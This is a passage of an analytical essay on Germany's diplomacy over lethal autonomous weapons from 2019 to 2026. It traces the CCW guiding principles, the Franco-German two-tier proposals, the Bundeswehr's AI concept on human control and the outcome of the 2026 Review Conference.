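Maas then looked for support outside the CCW. On 26 September 2019, foreign ministers met in New York as the Alliance for Multilateralism, a loose grouping that Germany and France had launched, and endorsed a declaration on LAWS that did not need Russian or Chinese consent. Germany finally had a political declaration, though a modest one. In the text, published with the eleven principles as *Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ministers called on states to help the GGE develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework" and encouraged them to apply the principles worldwide and expand them. They also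 asked that future weapons be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control", which is a much easier test to meet than human control because a state can control a weapon that no person is supervising.

Wareham called the declaration "yet another step" towards an inevitable treaty, but added in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2019) that the ministers should open treaty negotiations if they were serious.

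The CCW parties adopted the eleven principles on 15 November 2019, and Maas announced that the world had agreed on "red lines" for the first time. The background notes to the German Federal Foreign Office's press release, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), call the principles "the first politically binding regulations" and state that they contain many of the proposals in the Franco-German draft of 2018.

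### How much of the proposal survived

The claim about the draft is the easier one to check, even from summaries of what France and Germany had asked for.

| France and Germany, 2017 and 2018 | The eleven guiding principles, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Full compliance with international law | Yes: the laws of war apply fully to all weapons systems |
| Human accountability | Yes: people remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to a machine |
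| Reviews of new weapons | Yes: states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful |
| Human control over future lethal weapons | In part: a responsible human chain of command and control, and "human-machine interaction" of no fixed extent |
| More transparency | No |
| Code of conduct | No |
| Committee of technical experts | No |

The remaining principles cover matters such as hacking, theft by terrorists, risk assessment, the protection of civilian technology and the need to avoid attributing human qualities to machines.

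The Foreign Office was right that several of its proposals had survived, but they were mostly the ones that other states already accepted. Acheson had noted in November 2017 that every participating state believed the use of any weapon must comply with the laws of war, and the Non-Aligned Movement had submitted general principles of its own. Agreement still took some effort, because China had wanted to delete a paragraph on the laws of war from the GGE's 2017 report, worried that it might imply autonomous weapons could be lawful. The more distinctively Franco-German proposals, the committee and the code of conduct, had disappeared, and the commitment to human control had become much vaguer.

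The phrase "politically binding regulations" is harder to defend. The principles do bind politically in the sense that all the CCW parties, including the United States, Russia and China, had adopted them, and a government that ignored them would at least have to explain itself. They were also an advance on 2017, when Russia had refused to consider any concrete result. They could even be called a weak political declaration, though they did not carry that name.

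A regulation has to rule something out, but the principles add no limit on area or time and no minimum of human control, so it is difficult to find in them the red lines that Maas announced. They would allow the loitering munition that searches a marked stretch of road for armoured vehicles, provided that lawyers had reviewed it and a commander had ordered the launch and remained accountable for the result. If the same munition searched a whole province for a week, it might well break the laws of war, but those laws already applied before 2019.

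The eleven principles also fall short of an Ächtung in its weakest sense, a purely moral condemnation, because they do not condemn any weapon. The Franco-German declaration would have come closer, since states that commit themselves to human control at least implicitly reject weapons without it. Maas did not claim to have kept the coalition's promise. He said the principles had laid a foundation, but "this by far does not mean that we have reached our objective".

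## Germany's move towards binding rules, 2020 to 2026

After the guiding principles of 2019, Germany issued or joined several more texts on LAWS in Geneva, four of which matter most for the question of a ban. France and Germany wrote the *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden followed with a similar working paper (2022). In November 2024, Germany made a national statement to the CCW parties (Germany, 2024). In September 2025, it joined 41 other states in calling for negotiations, as the British campaign group Article 36 reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

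| Text | To prohibit | To regulate | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline with France, September 2021 | Fully autonomous lethal weapons operating completely outside a human chain of command and control | Other lethal weapons "featuring autonomy" | A "framework" of commitments, form left open |
| Seven-state paper, August 2022 | Almost the same class | The same | Commitments for the GGE to recommend, form left open |
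| German statement, November 2024 | Fully autonomous weapons | Weapons with autonomous functions | "Effective prohibition" within the CCW, form left open |
| 42-state statement, September 2025 | The draft rules it endorsed had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons, through "appropriate human judgement and control" | Formal negotiations on the draft rules |

In these years Germany changed its view of the legal form that rules should take, but the class of weapons that Germany itself wanted to ban barely changed. The evidence for the change on legal form is mostly in what the government told the Bundestag.

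### A narrow ban and a long list of conditions

Diplomats call the plan in the outline a two-tier approach because states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The CCW parties would promise not to "develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use" the prohibited ones. This promise was broader than China's 2018 offer, which had covered only use, but it applied to very few weapons. According to Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Germany supported a French definition under which a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and can modify its strategic mission. A loitering munition that searches a marked stretch of road for armoured vehicles cannot give itself a new mission, so it would stay legal.

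The outline is dated 27 September 2021, the day after the federal election. That autumn, the new coalition promised to work against weapons "completely" removed from human control. It may have adopted wording that German diplomats were already using.

Most of the outline concerns the weapons that states could keep. They would have to meet conditions such as these:

- lawyers review the weapon before the armed forces adopt it;
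- commanders and operators understand how it works and how it is likely to behave in its surroundings;
- a commander sets the objective, the types of target, and limits on area and time;
- a person approves any substantial change to the mission;
- operators can switch the weapon off, "unless technically not feasible".

The limits on area and time were an advance on the guiding principles, which have none. But they "may vary according to the situation", and the outline contains no figures. The exception for technical feasibility is also large, because armies want autonomy partly for places where jamming cuts the link between weapon and operator, who then cannot switch the weapon off.

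In 2022 the seven states dropped the committee of technical experts, which France and Germany had revived from their 2017 proposal, and added a legal argument. They wrote that weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war are already "de facto prohibited". On this reasoning, weapons completely outside human control were already unlawful, and states should commit to "outlaw" them, the usual English translation of *ächten*. The argument suited governments that, like France in 2018, saw no need for new law, because accepting it would mostly confirm existing law and would not commit them to negotiating a protocol.

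Other supporters of two tiers would ban much more. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, draws on the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch and describes a prohibited tier that includes unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. If the munition over the road looked for people instead of vehicles, the Red Cross would ban it, while Germany would allow it under the conditions above. Governments can therefore agree on two tiers without agreeing to ban any weapon now being built.

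Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, writing for SWP in July 2022, complained that Germany, unlike France, still had no national position on autonomous weapons. Germany had just co-written the outline, but they wanted a policy that also specified where the Bundeswehr might use partly autonomous weapons and how much human control it would need there. They saw the coalition's pledge as the only real marker of Germany's position. They suggested that the differences between the Foreign Office and the defence ministry, which they did not describe, might be one reason Germany had no such policy. They also thought that Berlin preferred to reach agreement with Washington, Paris and The Hague before acting.

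They also objected to the word "lethal" in the Franco-German proposals, because non-lethal weapons can cause great suffering too and are hard to distinguish from lethal ones.

### From a framework to a protocol

Russia boycotted the GGE's talks in March 2022, just after it invaded Ukraine, and SWP's researchers expected the group to fail that summer, but it survived. In 2023, Germany pushed for the first time for a "robust" mandate to negotiate elements of a legally binding instrument, according to the Bundesregierung's *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2024* (2025), the government's annual disarmament report. The report does not explain the change. Other parties evidently disagreed with Germany, because the GGE's mandate up to 2026 was to find consensus on elements of an instrument *or other possible measures*, which left room for another non-binding text.

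In April 2024, Al-Dailami, Nastić and other members of parliament from the small BSW party asked the government in *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme* whether it would work in the CCW for a ban (Ächtung) binding under international law. In response to earlier questions, the government had declined to comment on the coalition agreement's passage about autonomous weapons because the agreement was not an official government document. It had also described fully autonomous weapons as subject to "no framework of human control". The BSW members objected that this test was philosophical rather than technical, and asked whether a weapon would pass it if its operator could only start it and call it off.

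The government's reply appears to be Bundestag paper 20/11452. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, a critical commentary published by a circle of Social Democrats, Fersen (2026) reports that Berlin endorsed a legally binding additional protocol to the CCW in 2024. Germany therefore supported a protocol by 2024, a year after its diplomats began asking for binding elements and a decade after the first coalition pledge, the only one that mentioned international law.

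According to the Bundesregierung, Germany also voted for a resolution on LAWS in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in both 2023 and 2024. The full Assembly adopted its resolutions on 22 December 2023 and 2 December 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Letale autonome Waffensysteme*, 2024). The government's report does not give Germany's votes in the full Assembly and ends before the votes of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how Germany voted on those occasions.

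The votes in committee are weak evidence of support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views, but it did not ban or regulate anything. Germany submitted its views in response.

Germany wanted UN talks in New York to support the CCW talks in Geneva rather than replace them. In its November 2024 statement, it thanked Austria for a resolution that stressed the central role of the GGE and called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. Yet in a general statement to the same meeting, Germany (2024) regretted that Russia and a few other states had blocked CCW discussions on mines other than anti-personnel mines. Russia could also block a protocol on LAWS.

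On 5 September 2025, 42 states led by Brazil called for negotiations. They included 16 members of NATO, among them France and Germany but not Britain. Germany had kept its policy even though the CDU/CSU and the SPD, by then in government, had left the old pledge out of the foreign-policy chapter of their coalition agreement. Article 36 thought signing such a statement required very little of a government. It also warned that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations, or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

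### Control without interaction

In the spring of 2026 the government had to explain how all this fitted with its rearmament. Members of the far-right AfD asked how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while it helped NATO develop technical standards for the same systems. The answer of 1 April, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), divides weapons into three classes:

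- weapons with automated functions;
- weapons with autonomous functions under human control;
- fully autonomous weapons beyond human control.

The German government distinguishes between fully autonomous weapon systems, systems with autonomous functions and automated systems, and wants to ban only the first class. It also seeks international rules for the second, but mentions none for the third. Asked how it kept its policy coherent, it cited a "close working relationship" between the responsible offices, which hardly answers the question. The distinction between the three classes is a better answer, because NATO can set standards for weapons that Germany does not want to ban. In the same reply, the government counts AI-supported loitering munitions among the means of credible deterrence.

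Eight days later the defence ministry's AI concept came into force. The ministry kept it classified for four months and released a public version in August. Fersen quotes its central rule, that human control is "nicht gleichzusetzen mit menschlicher Interaktion" (not to be equated with human interaction). Under this rule, not every use of a weapon requires a person to interact with it. The level of human involvement required depends on the setting, and can be lower in air combat or at sea than in a city.

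The concept replaces interaction with four conditions, which it presents as the shared view of Germany and France. People must understand how the system works, validate the rules for its use, carry out the legal review, and set a precise framework for the mission, with its objective, types of target, duration and area. All four are in the 2021 outline, so the Bundeswehr was now applying at home much of what German diplomats had proposed internationally. But the list, as Fersen reports it, lacks two of the outline's other safeguards, human approval of changes to the mission and a means of switching the weapon off.

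Fersen objects that whoever sets such a framework decides about categories, while nobody decides about the particular person the weapon then finds and attacks. A defender of the concept could reply that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not choose individuals either. But the crew chooses the place and moment of the attack. With the loitering munition, a person chooses a road and a half-hour period, and software picks the place and moment within them.

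That July, Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, one of SWP's critics of 2022, welcomed the concept as up to date in the journal *Internationale Politik*. Sauer had feared in 2019 that the talks would end with a political declaration. The title of their article, "Bye bye, human in the loop", refers to the older formula in which a person has to approve each attack. The concept goes some way towards what Vohs and her co-authors had asked for in 2022, a national position that distinguished between settings, with tighter restrictions in cities and less need for human intervention with autonomous submarines. They had also wanted people to have options for intervening during an attack, which the four conditions do not include.

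Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an antimilitarist research group, criticised both the concept and its admirers. In Fersen's summary, he argued that wording of this kind is extremely rare in the literature and that in German it comes almost entirely from one of the two authors. He added that Airbus and the defence company Helsing are among the sponsors of the journal's publisher, and that the concept contains no guardrails or clear restrictions.

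The complaint about rarity is not very persuasive because, whatever the history of the exact wording, Dahlmann and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that the necessary control depends on the circumstances. Wiegold (2026), in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme*, traces the concept's context-dependent control to the experts' debate in the CCW. Sponsorship is a reason to read an article with care, but it does not make the rule wrong. Marischka's point about restrictions is much stronger, because a commander has to set a duration and an area, but the four conditions put no upper limit on either.

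### The text of September 2026

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called on states to open negotiations on a binding instrument at the Review Conference in November. The GGE met from 31 August for the last session of its mandate and agreed on its report early on 5 September, after overnight talks.

Delegates from the United States and Russia had spent the final round cutting the text. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, lists what went:

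- a reference to ethical standards;
- the explicit reference to human rights;
- a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI.

States also weakened or deleted passages on applying existing law, such as one on when to review a weapon again after a software update. Mines Action Canada had raised much the same problem in 2017. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, said states had also weakened the definition of an autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians. The remaining "elements of an instrument" left open whether the instrument would be binding.

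Germany did not object. Fersen notes that this can be read as a commitment to international rule-making, and an objection would have left the Review Conference without an agreed text. The cuts may also have mattered less to Germany than its 2021 and 2022 papers suggest, because a duty to have a person check every AI-generated target would have been difficult to reconcile with the defence ministry's new concept.

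### The Review Conference

Before the conference, the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee proposed that states draft a new CCW protocol by 2028. More than 70 parties supported binding rules, according to Rohrbach. The Bundestag's researchers nevertheless thought a protocol rather unlikely, because the United States and Russia opposed it.

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia, which wanted to restrict the right of the EU and other observers to speak, immediately refused to accept the agenda, and formal sessions could not be held without one. *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), a dpa report in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung, is the fullest account of what followed. Almost 100 countries wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban. The United States opposed a mandate for such negotiations, and Israel, Belarus and Britain had reservations about committing to a binding treaty. The Brazilian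 ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some people are hiding behind Russia".

In the early hours of 21 November the parties settled for less than the Peruvian proposal. Government experts are to work on further elements until 2028 and then propose whether these should become a binding treaty. In a press release reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry describes the result as a mandate to begin drafting an "instrument". That term leaves the legal form undecided, because an instrument, unlike a protocol, can be a mere declaration of the kind France and Germany had proposed in 2017.

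The ministry called this "a significant step forward", though it had reason to present the result favourably because a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. Thomas Küchenmeister of the German campaign called the mandate "wachsweich" (soft as wax) and saw no ambition in it to ban autonomous weapons soon.

Germany entered the conference supporting a binding treaty that would ban weapons completely removed from human control and impose conditions on other systems with autonomous functions. During the week, its delegation made clear that it would accept less to avoid blocking consensus. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's report contains no German comment on the outcome.

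By the last night, it was sensible for Germany to accept less. The GGE's old mandate was running out, and a German veto would have stopped the talks without bringing a treaty any closer. The decision is harder to justify if the delegation said early in the week that it would accept less, because the governments that opposed a treaty would then have known that Germany did not need a concession from them.
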